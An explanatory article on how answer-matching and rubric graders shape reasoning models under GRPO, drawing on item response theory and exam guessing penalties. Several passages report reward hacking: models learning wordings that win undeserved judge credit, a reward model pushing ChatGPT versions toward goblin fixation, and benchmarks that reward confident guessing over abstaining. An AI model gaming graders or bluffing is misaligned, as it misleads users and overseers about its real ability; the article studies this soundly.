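# What answer-matching graders teach reasoning models compared with partial credit rubrics

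## How answer matching and rubrics score the same solution

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls these steps a "chain of thought" and attributes much of the recent progress on mathematics, coding and scientific questions to reasoning models. Developers first train such a model on a large amount of text, then refine it, largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, a grader scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. When the grader is an automatic check on a task with a definite result, such as a mathematics problem, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

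A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each at random, with likelier tokens chosen more often. Sixteen attempts at one problem therefore produce sixteen different sampled solutions. The program or model that grades them is called the verifier, and the grade is called the reward.

The reward stands in for something harder to measure, so a model can raise its reward without doing better at what the reward was meant to measure. This is usually called reward hacking. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives an early example from a video game, in which a boat circled to collect power-ups and never finished the race.

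### Two graders and their formulas

Answer matching grades a solution only by its final answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes how the verifier extracts that answer, puts it into a standard form and tests whether it is equivalent to a reference answer.

reward = 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer, otherwise 0

The best-known use of this reward is in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company had its model write each mathematical answer inside a box so that a fixed rule could find and check it. A second reward, weighted equally, went to solutions that kept their reasoning between designated tags. Neither reward depended on what the reasoning contained. DeepSeek-AI deliberately constrained only the format, to observe how the model's reasoning developed during training without steering its content. For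 the first version of the model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the company also skipped the usual earlier stage of training on example solutions, because it hypothesized that human reasoning patterns might limit what the model could discover.

A rubric is a list of criteria, often with weights, and a solution that meets some of them earns partial credit. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each question in medicine and science, working from a reference answer. An "essential" criterion weighed 1.0, an "important" one 0.7 and an "optional" one 0.3, while avoiding a known pitfall counted for 0.9. A second language model, the judge, then decided yes or no on each criterion. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the resulting reward in a form that keeps desired and undesired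 criteria apart:

reward = (weight of desired criteria met + weight of undesired criteria avoided) ÷ total weight of all criteria

The resulting score always lies between 0 and 1. Some rubric rewards are not computed as a sum. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall score, which worked better in their tests than using fixed weights.

They also point out that answer matching is itself a rubric, with a single criterion of weight 1. A rubric for a mathematics problem will normally include "reaches the right answer" among its criteria, so the practical choice is how much of the reward depends on the answer and how much on the work that leads to it.

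### From a grade to a change in the model

Most training runs that compare these graders use the algorithm Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The older standard method trained a second model, about as large as the first, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO removes the second model and instead compares each solution's reward with the rewards of other solutions to the same problem.

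For every problem the training program samples a group of solutions (64 in the original work, 16 for DeepSeek-R1), and the verifier scores each of them. The program then works out each solution's advantage, which is its standing within the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. Every token in the solution receives the same advantage. A positive advantage means the update makes each token more likely to follow the ones before it, and a negative advantage makes it less likely. To keep the updates small, the program stops rewarding a change once a token's probability has moved outside a set range around its old value, and it penalizes the model for differing from a reference copy of itself.

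Hou (2026) notes in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* that adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by a positive constant, leaves the advantages unchanged. A strict marker who takes a tenth off every solution therefore teaches the model the same thing as a lenient one who doesn't. Only the order and relative spacing of the rewards within the group matter. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

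Dividing by the standard deviation also gives lopsided groups more weight in training, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Under answer matching, a lone right answer among sixteen gets an advantage of about +3.87, while each right answer in an evenly split group gets +1. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division. This changes the size of each advantage but not its sign, which determines whether training makes a solution more or less likely.

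### One equation, four solutions

Suppose we ask a model to solve 3(x − 2) = x + 6, whose answer is x = 6, and it samples these four solutions.

| Solution | Working |
|---|---|
| Sound and right | 3x − 6 = x + 6, so 2x = 12, so x = 12 ÷ 2 = 6 |
| Sound, with a final slip | 3x − 6 = x + 6, so 2x = 12, so x = 12 ÷ 2 = 5 |
| Invalid but right | 3x − 2 = x + 6, so 2x = 8, so x = 8 − 2 = 6 |
| Invalid and wrong | 3x − 2 = x + 6, so 2x = 8, so x = 8 + 2 = 10 |

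The invalid but right solution makes two mistakes that happen to cancel. It does not multiply the 2 by the 3 when it opens the bracket, and later it subtracts the coefficient of x instead of dividing by it. Such a solution is an unsound correct answer, meaning that its final line is right but its reasoning does not establish it.

Answer matching scores the four solutions 1, 0, 1 and 0. A teacher might mark them with a rubric like this one, whose weights add up to 10.

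| Criterion | Weight | Sound and right | Sound, final slip | Invalid but right | Invalid and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the bracket correctly | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Collects like terms correctly from the line before | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Divides by the coefficient of x | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ends with x = 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Undesired: adds or subtracts the coefficient (credit for avoiding it) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
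| Reward (total ÷ 10) | | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The group-relative step subtracts the group's mean reward from each solution's reward and divides by the standard deviation. The answer-matching rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the right answers get (1 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = +1 and the wrong ones get −1. The rubric rewards have a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of about 0.364, so the solution with the slip gets (0.8 − 0.55) ÷ 0.364, or about +0.69.

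| Solution | Advantage, answer matching | Advantage, rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and right | +1 | +1.24 |
| Sound, with a final slip | −1 | +0.69 |
| Invalid but right | +1 | −0.69 |
| Invalid and wrong | −1 | −1.24 |

Both graders push the model toward the solution with sound reasoning and a right answer, and away from the one with invalid reasoning and a wrong answer. They differ on the other two. Answer matching makes the solution whose blunders cancel out to give the right answer more likely, and the careful solution with one bad division less likely. The rubric does the reverse. Much of the argument over how to grade reasoning models is about how common these two kinds of solution are and what happens to a model that learns from them.

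The rubric's result depends on its weights, though. If the weight of the final answer rises from 2 to 7 and the other four weights stay the same, the two middle solutions both score 8 out of 15, which is also the group mean, so their advantages are zero. Above 7, the signs of their advantages flip and match those from answer matching. On this problem, a partial credit scheme that puts more than about half its weight on the answer would also reinforce the cancelling blunders.

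These rubric scores also assume a grader who always notices the unmultiplied 2 and can't be persuaded to give credit for a criterion the solution doesn't meet. In practice, answer checkers reject correct answers in unexpected formats, and models in training find wordings that persuade the judge to give undeserved credit.

### One number for the whole solution

A rubric marker checks each line, but the model learns only from the total score. In the example, the incorrect line 12 ÷ 2 = 5 receives +0.69, as do the sound lines above it, and the one correct step in the solution that reaches the right answer through invalid reasoning receives −0.69. Answer matching also gives every line in a solution the same value, and it checks only the final answer.

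In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,000 solutions to mathematics problems from a model with 8 billion parameters and judged each step separately. In solutions with a right final answer, 18.2% of the steps were wrong, and answer matching would have reinforced them because it gives the whole solution a single reward. In solutions with a wrong final answer, 49.9% of the steps were correct and would have been penalised. Averaging over many solutions should offset some of these penalties, since correct steps also appear in solutions that succeed, but only for problems that the model sometimes solves.

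Process supervision addresses the defect directly by scoring individual steps. *DeepSeekMath* includes a version in which a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards for its own step and all later ones. Process supervision needs a grader that can judge every step, which is much harder than comparing two numbers.

The two graders also differ on hard problems. If all four solutions had ended in a slip, answer matching would have given 0, 0, 0, 0 and the model would have learned nothing from the group. Hou ran into this with a model of one billion parameters on school word problems. With one prompt format and no worked examples, the model answered 0.08% of them correctly. A group of eight solutions then had a 99.4% chance of being all wrong, so only about 40 of 6,400 groups would have given the model anything to learn from. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised the success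 rate to 18.3%, and about 80% of groups became informative.

A rubric can give failed solutions different scores, which provides a training signal where answer matching provides none. But the normalisation also magnifies small differences in reward. Four solutions with rubric rewards of 0.82, 0.80, 0.82 and 0.80 receive advantages of +1, −1, +1 and −1, the same as if two had been perfect and two worthless. When solutions are nearly equal in quality, small differences in the judge's scores therefore determine the entire training signal.

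### Measuring a performer and teaching one

A training reward changes the model being graded. The next batch of solutions comes from a model that the grader's scores have slightly altered, so any consistent grading error becomes part of what the model learns. An examination mark, by contrast, records what a student could do on the day. Marking doesn't change the student's abilities, so if the marker errs on one script in fifty, roughly one result in fifty is wrong.

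Answer matching is an excellent way to measure whether a model's answers are correct. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) had a small language model decide whether another model's responses to hard problems from a mathematics benchmark matched the reference answers. Its verdicts, which were not used to train any model, had an agreement of 0.97 with the true verdicts, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

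Hou used the same verifier to select solutions and to train a model. For selection, it picked the best of 32 ready-made solutions to each of 512 word problems. A perfect verifier raised accuracy from 20.9% for a random pick to 77.2%. When Hou reversed one verdict in ten at random, accuracy fell to 53.1%, a loss of more than 40% of the gain. In training, 80 steps with the perfect verifier raised the model's accuracy from 18.3% to 44.4%. With one verdict in ten reversed, two runs reached 42.1% and 45.9%, so the errors caused no measurable loss. Random reversals shrink the differences between expected rewards by the same proportion, and the advantage formula cancels out this change. The remaining noise averages out over many solutions.

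A verifier that checked only the format of the answer was useless for picking solutions, at 21.3%. Used as a reward, it trained the model to produce the right format 97% of the time, but accuracy reached only 26.0% and 22.5%. The experiment is small, with one model and two runs per condition, but it separates two kinds of error that a single accuracy figure would combine: random errors, which average out during training, and consistent errors, which the model learns to exploit.

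This is why testing a grader on a fixed set of solutions can mislead. Gupta and Joshi observe that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong solutions. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, similarly argues that a grader can agree with people on ordinary behaviour but fail on the behaviour that training encourages, although nobody has yet measured this on robots. Rogero describes a case at OpenAI in which a reward model for a "nerdy" persona gave higher scores to text that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. That preference would have distorted a few scores in a one-off marking exercise, but using it as a reward left several versions of ChatGPT fixated on such creatures.

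*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training is slow whenever the rewards barely differ among the solutions a model is likely to write, however accurately the grader ranks them. With answer matching, if the model solves a problem with probability p, the variance of the reward is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at even odds and about 0.001 when the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts. A less accurate grader that gives failed solutions different scores may change the model's behavior sooner, though possibly for the worse. The paper also shows that a grader can work well for one model and leave another barely improving, so a ranking of graders is incomplete if it ignores the model being trained.

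## The partial credit model and what partly right answers reveal

Test makers had to choose between marking the answer and marking the work long before language models, and they can calculate what they lose with each choice. They use item response theory, which models a person's chance of each possible score on an item (one question on a test) from the person's ability and the item's difficulty. *A Rasch Model for Partial Credit Scoring* (Masters, 1982) extends the theory to partly right answers by deriving the partial credit model, which covers items with two or more ordered scores.

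### From one step to several

Masters built on a model that the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch introduced in the 1950s for items with only right and wrong answers. Rasch put people and items on a single scale:

chance of a right answer = e^(θ − δ) ÷ (1 + e^(θ − δ))

Here θ (theta) is the person's ability, δ (delta) is the item's difficulty and e is a constant, about 2.718. A person whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. One more unit of ability raises the chance to 73%, and two more raise it to 88%. The units are called logits, and the scale's zero point is arbitrary.

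Rasch's formula has no term for how sharply an item separates strong from weak examinees, so all items count alike. The number of right answers therefore contains all the information the test provides about a person's ability. Two people with 17 right answers out of 30 get the same estimate, even if one solved harder items.

Wright and Masters (1982), in *Rating Scale Analysis*, explain the extension to partial credit with the item √(9.0/0.3 − 5). A student earns one point for getting 30 from the division, a second for subtracting to get 25, and a third for the square root, 5. The partial credit model applies Rasch's formula to each pair of neighboring scores. Among people who score either 0 or 1, the chance of a 1 depends on ability and on a first step difficulty, δ₁. Among people who score either 1 or 2, the chance of a 2 depends on ability and on δ₂, and so on. Since the probabilities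 of all the scores must add up to one, it follows that

P(x) = e^[(θ − δ₁) + … + (θ − δₓ)] ÷ (the sum of the same expression over all scores from 0 to m)

P(x) is the probability of scoring x on an item with a maximum score of m, and the numerator includes the difficulties of only the x completed steps. For a score of 0, no steps are completed, so the numerator is e⁰, or 1. When m is 1, the formula reduces to Rasch's.

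### A two-step item at three levels of ability

Suppose the two steps of an item have difficulties of −1 and +1. For a person of ability 0, the numerators in the model are 1 for a score of 0, e¹ = 2.72 for a score of 1, and e^(1 − 1) = 1 for a score of 2. Dividing each by their sum, 4.72, gives probabilities of 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21. In *The Partial Credit Model and the One-Item Rating Scale Model*, Linacre defines the difficulty of a whole item as the ability at which the lowest and highest scores are equally likely, which is 0 here.

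A score is useful to a tester if people of slightly different ability tend to get different scores. Item response theory measures this with a quantity called information. The information from separate items adds up, and the standard error of an ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total.

Verhelst and Verstralen (2008) point out in *Some Considerations on the Partial Credit Model* that in Rasch models, the information at a given ability equals the variance of the score. At ability 0, the mean score is 1. Scores of 0 and 2 are each one point from the mean and each have probability 0.212, so the variance, and therefore the information, is 0.212 + 0.212, or about 0.42.

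Now suppose the marker gives credit only for a complete solution. If p is the chance of full marks, the information is the square of p's slope (how fast p rises with ability) divided by p(1 − p). At ability 0, p and its slope are both 0.212, so the information is 0.212² ÷ (0.212 × 0.788) = 0.27.

| | Ability −2 | Ability 0 | Ability +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of scoring 0 | 0.72 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
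| Chance of scoring 1 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| Chance of scoring 2 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Information with partial credit | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Information if only full marks count | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.22 |

Partial credit yields about six times as much information as all-or-nothing marking for the weak examinee, but almost no more for the strong one. A person of ability −2 finishes the item about once in 75 attempts but gets halfway in more than a quarter of them, and all-or-nothing marking scores those half-solutions the same as blank pages. With twenty such items, the standard error at ability −2 would be 0.46 logits with partial credit and 1.13 without it.

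The gain from partial credit depends on how often people stop halfway. Swapping the two difficulties makes the first step hard and the second easy, so most people who manage the first step also finish. At ability 0, the probabilities of no, partial and full credit become 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42, and partial credit gives only 16% more information than full marks alone. At ability −2, it gives about 1.7 times as much information as full marks alone, compared with six times before the swap. Even many intermediate scores add little information if solutions seldom earn them.

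### What a step difficulty means

People have long disagreed about whether a later step can be easier than an earlier one. Wright and Masters see nothing wrong with a later step being easier. A student must reach 25 before taking its square root, but may well find the root easier than the earlier division of 9.0 by 0.3.

David Andrich, whose rating scale model Masters extended, regards disordered difficulties as a fault in the marking scheme. Suppose teachers award fail, pass, credit and distinction, and the estimated boundary between pass and credit is higher than the one between credit and distinction. A student on the border between pass and credit would then be more able than a student on the border between credit and distinction, which contradicts the meaning of the grades.

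Verhelst and Verstralen reject the assumption that δ₂ measures the difficulty of the second step. They imagine two three-step items that differ only in the last step, which is a square root in one version and a very hard integral in the other. In both, 10% of a group of equally able students score 0, 45% score 1, and 45% complete the second step. In the square-root version, 15% stop there with a score of 2 and 30% finish. Almost nobody solves the integral, so nearly all of the 45% score 2. But δ₂ is based only on the proportions scoring 1 and 2, which are 45% and 15% in the square-root version and about 45% each in the integral version. As a result, δ₂ is about 1.1 logits higher in the square-root version, although the second step is identical.

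The objection is sound, and the two-step item above illustrates it. A person of ability 0 completes its first step 79% of the time, while Rasch's formula would give 73% for a separate item of difficulty −1, so the parameters describe the item as a whole. Verhelst and Verstralen recommend a different model for solutions that do proceed in sequence. It treats each step as a Rasch item that a person attempts only after completing the previous one.

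They also find a better justification for the partial credit model. It correctly describes the total score on a group of yes-or-no marks even when those marks depend on one another, as long as different groups are independent given ability. Test makers call such a group a testlet, and NCME's *Module 35 Polytomous IRT Models I* (2025) lists testlets among the common uses of models for items with more than two scores. An equally weighted rubric is much like a testlet, because a solution that expands a bracket wrongly will usually fail the criterion for the final answer too.

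Two other models relax Masters's assumptions. Eiji Muraki's generalized partial credit model multiplies each (θ − δ) by a discrimination parameter, a, which is large for items whose scores rise steeply with ability. An item's information is then a² times the variance of its score. According to *A Selection Procedure for Polytomous Items in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, an item's information can have as many peaks as the item has steps, so one item can measure well at two levels of ability and poorly in between. Wright and Masters leave out discrimination on purpose, because with it the unweighted total score no longer contains all the information about ability.

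R. Darrell Bock's nominal model estimates a separate slope for each possible response, without requiring the marker to order the responses beforehand. The estimates show which wrong answers able people tend to choose. The model seems well suited to multiple-choice questions, although *Multiple-Choice Tests* (2014) warns that models with several response categories misestimate the information in these questions.

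### Gains on real tests

Wright and Masters compared the two kinds of scoring using 321 students' answers to a 30-item multiple-choice physics test. A student who chose wrongly could try again. A right answer earned 2 points on the first try and 1 point on the second. About 54% of the responses earned full marks and 22% earned partial credit.

Partial credit barely helped over the whole group. The separation index, which divides the true spread of abilities by the typical measurement error, rose from 1.74 with right-or-wrong scoring to 1.77 with partial credit. Most of these students could get many items right the first time. Among students two standard deviations below the mean, though, ten items with partial credit gave as much information as fifteen scored right or wrong. This gain is where the model predicts it, but much smaller than the sixfold gain in the worked example, where the weak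 examinee almost never finished.

Some of the partial credit went to guesses. One item asked which of five appliances would not work with the fuse shown in the plug, and the answer was the electric kettle. Among the weakest students who missed it the first time, 34% got it on the second try, though the model predicted 19%. In the strongest group 33% did, though the model predicted 55%. Once students had missed the point of the question, ability no longer helped, and Wright and Masters think most of them guessed. The item fitted the Rasch model reasonably well when only first tries counted and badly when second tries counted in full.

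The choice of scoring also changed who came out ahead. One student got 17 items right on the first try and 12 of the other 13 on the second, for 46 points under partial credit. Another got 18 right on the first try but only 2 of the remaining 12 on the second, for 38 points. Right-or-wrong scoring puts the student with 18 slightly ahead. Wright and Masters treat the contrast as a difference between people that a single ability scale can't represent, and they don't say which student knows more physics.

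Fewer categories can work better, even without guessing. Stone and Wright (1994), in *Maximizing rating scale information*, merged neighboring replies in different ways on a fear questionnaire that had five possible replies, from "not at all" to "a lot". Three levels separated people best. One of the two-level versions did almost as well as the original five, presumably because the respondents did not distinguish consistently between "somewhat", "more" and "a lot".

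These methods have been in routine use for decades. Donoghue (1994), in *An Empirical Examination of the IRT Information of Polytomously Scored Reading Items*, applied the generalized partial credit model to items from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, the main US survey of what pupils know. NCES, the federal education statistics agency, still used the model in the assessment's 2012 parameter tables. *Information Functions of the Generalized Partial Credit Model* uses the survey's items to study how merging score categories affects information.

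### The same variance in training

For a right-or-wrong Rasch item, information is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a correct answer. This is also the variance of an answer-matching reward. A tester can't use an item that everyone fails to distinguish stronger test takers from weaker ones, just as a model learns nothing under GRPO from a group of solutions with equal rewards.

The correspondence is exact in a simplified case where the model has only one adjustable number, its ability θ, and solves the two-step item with the probabilities in the table. With large groups, the push that GRPO gives to θ is the rate at which the expected reward rises with θ, divided by the reward's standard deviation. In the partial credit model, the expected score rises at a rate equal to the score's variance, so the push equals the standard deviation, which is the square root of the information. If only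 full marks count, the push is the slope of the chance of success, p, divided by √(p(1 − p)), which is again the square root of the information. At ability −2, the push is 0.48 with partial credit and 0.20 without. At ability +2, it is 0.48 with partial credit and 0.47 without.

The difference between the two schemes at low ability is sharper in small groups. At ability −2, there is an 81% chance that none of the solutions in a group of sixteen is complete, in which case answer matching scores them all 0. With partial credit, the chance that all sixteen get the same score is about 0.5%. At ability +2, that chance is about 0.5% under either scheme.

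The rewards in real rubric training vary less than the number of criteria suggests. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, sampled groups of solutions from several models on medical, scientific and other tasks. Depending on the model and dataset, 52% to 80% of the criteria received the same verdict for every solution in a group. These criteria don't affect the advantages when the reward is an ordinary weighted sum.

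### Item response models for rubrics and judges

Yazdani and colleagues then built a reward from item response theory. They treat each solution as an examinee and each criterion as an item with its own difficulty and discrimination. A small network predicts these two values from the text of the task and the criterion. The reward is the quality level that best explains the solution's whole pattern of passes and failures, given a mild prior assumption that extreme quality is rare.

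In a Rasch model, two solutions that meet the same number of criteria would still tie, because only the total counts. To break such ties, the researchers replaced Rasch's curve with the cumulative normal curve, which has a very similar shape but means the difficulty of the criteria can change the ranking. With equal discrimination for all criteria, the new curve separated 83% of the tied pairs on medical tasks and 39% on science tasks.

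The effect on training was mixed. Averaged over four datasets, a 4-billion-parameter model met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria than it did after training on summed points. Its gains on medicine and science were largest for criteria that the untrained model often missed. A model half that size scored 0.2 points lower than with the ordinary sum, and an older 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.1 points higher. Each condition had only one training run, so even the 1.7-point gain needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

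The stronger result is that training can work with fewer judgments. A tester can shorten an exam by asking the questions that are most informative at a person's estimated ability, and the same calculation can choose which criteria to judge for a group of solutions. When the judge assessed only half the criteria, the 4-billion-parameter model scored within 0.1 points of ordinary training on the full rubric. On the medical and science tasks, this cut requests to the judge by 49%.

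Item response models can also test the judge. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) had seven language models rate the same texts and images under four slightly different wordings of the instructions. They treated each wording as an item and the quality of the text or image as the ability being measured. They rejected the partial credit model because it assumes that all items discriminate equally, whereas a judge may discriminate better under one wording than another. They used Fumiko Samejima's graded response model instead, which gives the chance that a rating will reach each level or a higher one.

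Their reliability measure is the share of the variance in estimated quality that comes from real differences rather than uncertainty in the estimates. For three qualities of dialogue that the judges rated on 3-point scales, it was between 0.57 and 0.87. As with the fear questionnaire, extra categories helped only up to a point. Reliability rose to between 0.90 and 0.95 on 5-point scales, but 7-point scales brought no consistent further gain, and one judge's figure for naturalness fell from 0.94 to 0.81.

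When the judges rated images, their reliability was between 0.80 and 0.96, among the highest in the study, yet their scores barely correlated with human ratings. High reliability therefore did not mean that they measured the right thing, and information has the same limitation. It measures how well a score separates solutions along some scale, but a person still has to check that the scale is the intended one.

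### A fixed examinee

Masters's model describes a person whose ability stays fixed during the test and who does not adapt to the marking scheme. It does not account for incentives. The imaginary model with one adjustable number could raise its reward only by becoming more able. A real language model has billions of adjustable numbers, and some of the changes that would raise its score have little to do with ability. For example, it might guess more often or learn phrases that the judge tends to accept. A reward for partial progress can also leave a model stuck before it reaches full solutions.

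Lucky second tries on the fuse question added noise to the estimates for 321 students, and a routine check of how well each item fitted the model exposed the problem. But if the same points had been rewards, they would have made both strong and weak students more likely to guess in the next round.

Yazdani and colleagues allow for part of this. They point out that earlier uses of item response theory measured a fixed examinee, and they update their difficulty estimates after every training step as the model changes. But the updates rely on the judge's verdicts, so if a criterion's pass rate rises because the model has learned wording that satisfies the judge, the procedure estimates that the criterion has become easier. In simulated tests with a judge that was too lenient toward long responses, the new reward stayed slightly less faithful to the error-free scores than a plain count of the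 criteria met.

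## Penalties for wrong answers, in examinations and in language models

The students who guessed at the fuse question in Wright and Masters's physics test risked nothing, and a model trained by answer matching is in the same position. A wrong answer and a blank both earn 0, so even a 1% chance of being right gives a guess a higher expected score than "I don't know". Test makers have long tried to remove this incentive by deducting marks for wrong answers, and AI researchers now train language models with similar deductions.

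### The correction for guessing

Suppose a student picks at random among k options. The pick is right with probability 1/k and wrong with probability (k − 1)/k. If a wrong answer costs c marks, the student can expect to gain 1/k − c(k − 1)/k, which is zero when c = 1/(k − 1). This gives the classical correction for guessing:

corrected score = right answers − wrong answers ÷ (k − 1)

With five options, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.25 marks. The SAT, a US college entrance test, made the same deduction until 2016, according to Business Insider's *The Entire Strategy For Scoring High On The SAT Just Changed*. If a student knows 40 of 60 answers and guesses the other 20, on average four guesses are right and sixteen are wrong, so the corrected score is 44 − 16 ÷ 4 = 40, the number of answers the student knew.

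Many students can rule out an option or two, but the derivation assumes that they either know an answer or have no idea. If a student's favorite option has probability p of being right, the expected mark for answering is p − 0.25(1 − p), which is positive whenever p is above 0.2. Ruling out one option of five raises p to 0.25 and the expected mark to about 0.06. Ruling out three raises p to 0.5 and the expected mark to about 0.38.

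On a five-option question, the option a student thinks most likely must have a probability of at least 0.2. Budescu and Bar-Hillel show in *To Guess or Not to Guess* (1993) that, under the correction for guessing, a student who wants the highest expected score therefore always does at least as well by answering as by omitting. The correction removes the expected gain from blind guessing, but it gives such a student no reason to leave a question blank when they don't know the answer.

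A larger penalty for wrong answers raises the confidence at which answering is worthwhile. If a correct answer scores 1 and a blank scores 0, then for answering to raise the expected score only above a confidence of t, the penalty L must satisfy t − L(1 − t) = 0, so L = t ÷ (1 − t).

| Answering pays above | Charge for a wrong answer | Expected marks at 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.6 |
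| 20% | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 |

An examiner can create the same incentives by giving zero marks for a wrong answer and t marks for a blank, because rescaling one set of marks and adding a constant gives the other.

### How students respond

These thresholds assume that students can judge their own chances and care only about expected marks. Budescu and Bar-Hillel conclude that it is very hard to write adequate instructions for anyone else. Tests with a correction usually discourage guessing, which is poor advice for a student with partial knowledge. If two students can each rule out two of the five options on 20 questions, a guess among the remaining options is right one time in three and worth 1/6 of a mark on average. A bold student who answers all 20 gains 3.3 marks on average, while a cautious one who leaves them blank gains nothing, so their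 scores reflect their attitude to risk as well as their knowledge.

The wording of the rules may matter too. Prospect theory, a psychological account of choice under risk, holds that people gamble more readily to avoid a loss than to secure a gain. *Prospect Theory Analysis of Guessing in Multiple Choice Tests* applies this to exams in three experiments, in which participants stated how certain they would need to be before answering questions on hypothetical tests. The certainty they required shifted with the framing, as the theory predicts, though people may behave differently when a real grade is at stake.

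Other schemes let students report partial knowledge. In elimination marking, students cross out the options they believe are wrong. With five options, each wrong option crossed out earns 1 point and crossing out the right one loses 4, so crossing out an option at random earns 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0 points on average. A student who has narrowed the question to two options can earn 3 of the 4 available points by crossing out the other three. Under the classical correction, the same student would have to guess and would get either 1 mark or −0.25.

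*Experiential Learning and Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Bickel, 2009) describes confidence marking in decision analysis exams, where students give a probability to every option. The scoring rule is "strictly proper", meaning that students do best by giving their true beliefs. The simplest such rule is the Brier score, which deducts the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the option is right, 0 if it is wrong). A student who believes an option is 60% likely to be right loses 0.24 on average by stating 60%, and 0.40 by claiming certainty.

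### Why the SAT dropped its penalty

The College Board, which runs the SAT, announced in March 2014 that the redesigned test would count only right answers, to take some of the strategy out of test-taking (Education Week, 2014). The board's president, David Coleman, spoke of costly test preparation and students' "unproductive anxiety". The board may also have had a commercial motive, since 1.8 million students in the class of 2013 took the rival ACT and 1.7 million took the SAT. In draft plans the following month, the board cut the options per question from five to four because the fifth added little to the measurement (Education Week, 2014).

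The decision matches the advice of Budescu and Bar-Hillel, who had endorsed counting only right answers because the rule discourages omissions and still works when students differ in motivation or misjudge their own uncertainty. If everyone answers all N questions, the penalty doesn't affect the ranking. With five options, the corrected score is then 1.25 × right answers − 0.25 × N, so students with more right answers still rank higher. Dropping the penalty mainly helps students who had been leaving questions blank. It also makes scores depend partly on luck, since twenty blind guesses among four options earn 5 marks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.9.

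A college entrance test can be useful without measuring whether students know the limits of their knowledge. But people who rely on a language model's answers often can't check them, so a confident wrong answer may be much worse for them than no answer.

### Benchmarks that reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that hallucinations, or plausible falsehoods from a language model, persist partly because developers compare models on tests that reward guessing. Of the ten influential benchmarks they reviewed, nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a 10-point rubric, but its wording suggests 3 or 4 points for a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors. Partial credit can therefore also reward bluffing if the rubric scores an honest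 "I don't know" below an answer with errors.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the work, compares two OpenAI models on 4,326 short factual questions. Three of its four authors have worked at OpenAI. The last column of the table adds what each model would score per 100 questions if each wrong answer lost one mark.

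| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score with a charge of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | −54.9 |

o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini on ordinary accuracy, although it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. When GPT-5-mini is told to guess, it scores higher than o4-mini. Its extra guesses were right only about 9% of the time, while the answers it gave without that instruction were right 43% of the time. The model could evidently distinguish, to some extent, the questions it could answer from those it could not, and the instruction changed only whether it used that ability.

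Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question itself, so that a model can adjust as a student would. They tested this on four leading models in February 2026. When the penalty was one mark, stating it raised GPT-5's average score per question from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the four, gained only 0.03. When the stated penalty was 3 or 9 marks, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by answering nothing.

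Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. With no stated penalty for wrong answers, this lowered Gemini's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer trying to maximize accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty of one mark, it raised the model's score from 0.43 to 0.52. The researchers accept that real users rarely state a penalty, so their test can't measure how well a model judges the stakes for itself.

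### Training a model to abstain

In training, a penalty for wrong answers has no effect until the model sometimes abstains. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by a positive constant, doesn't change GRPO's advantages. Without abstentions, rewards of 1 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one therefore have the same effect as 1 and 0. For the same reason, a penalty doesn't change the ranking of students when nobody omits a question.

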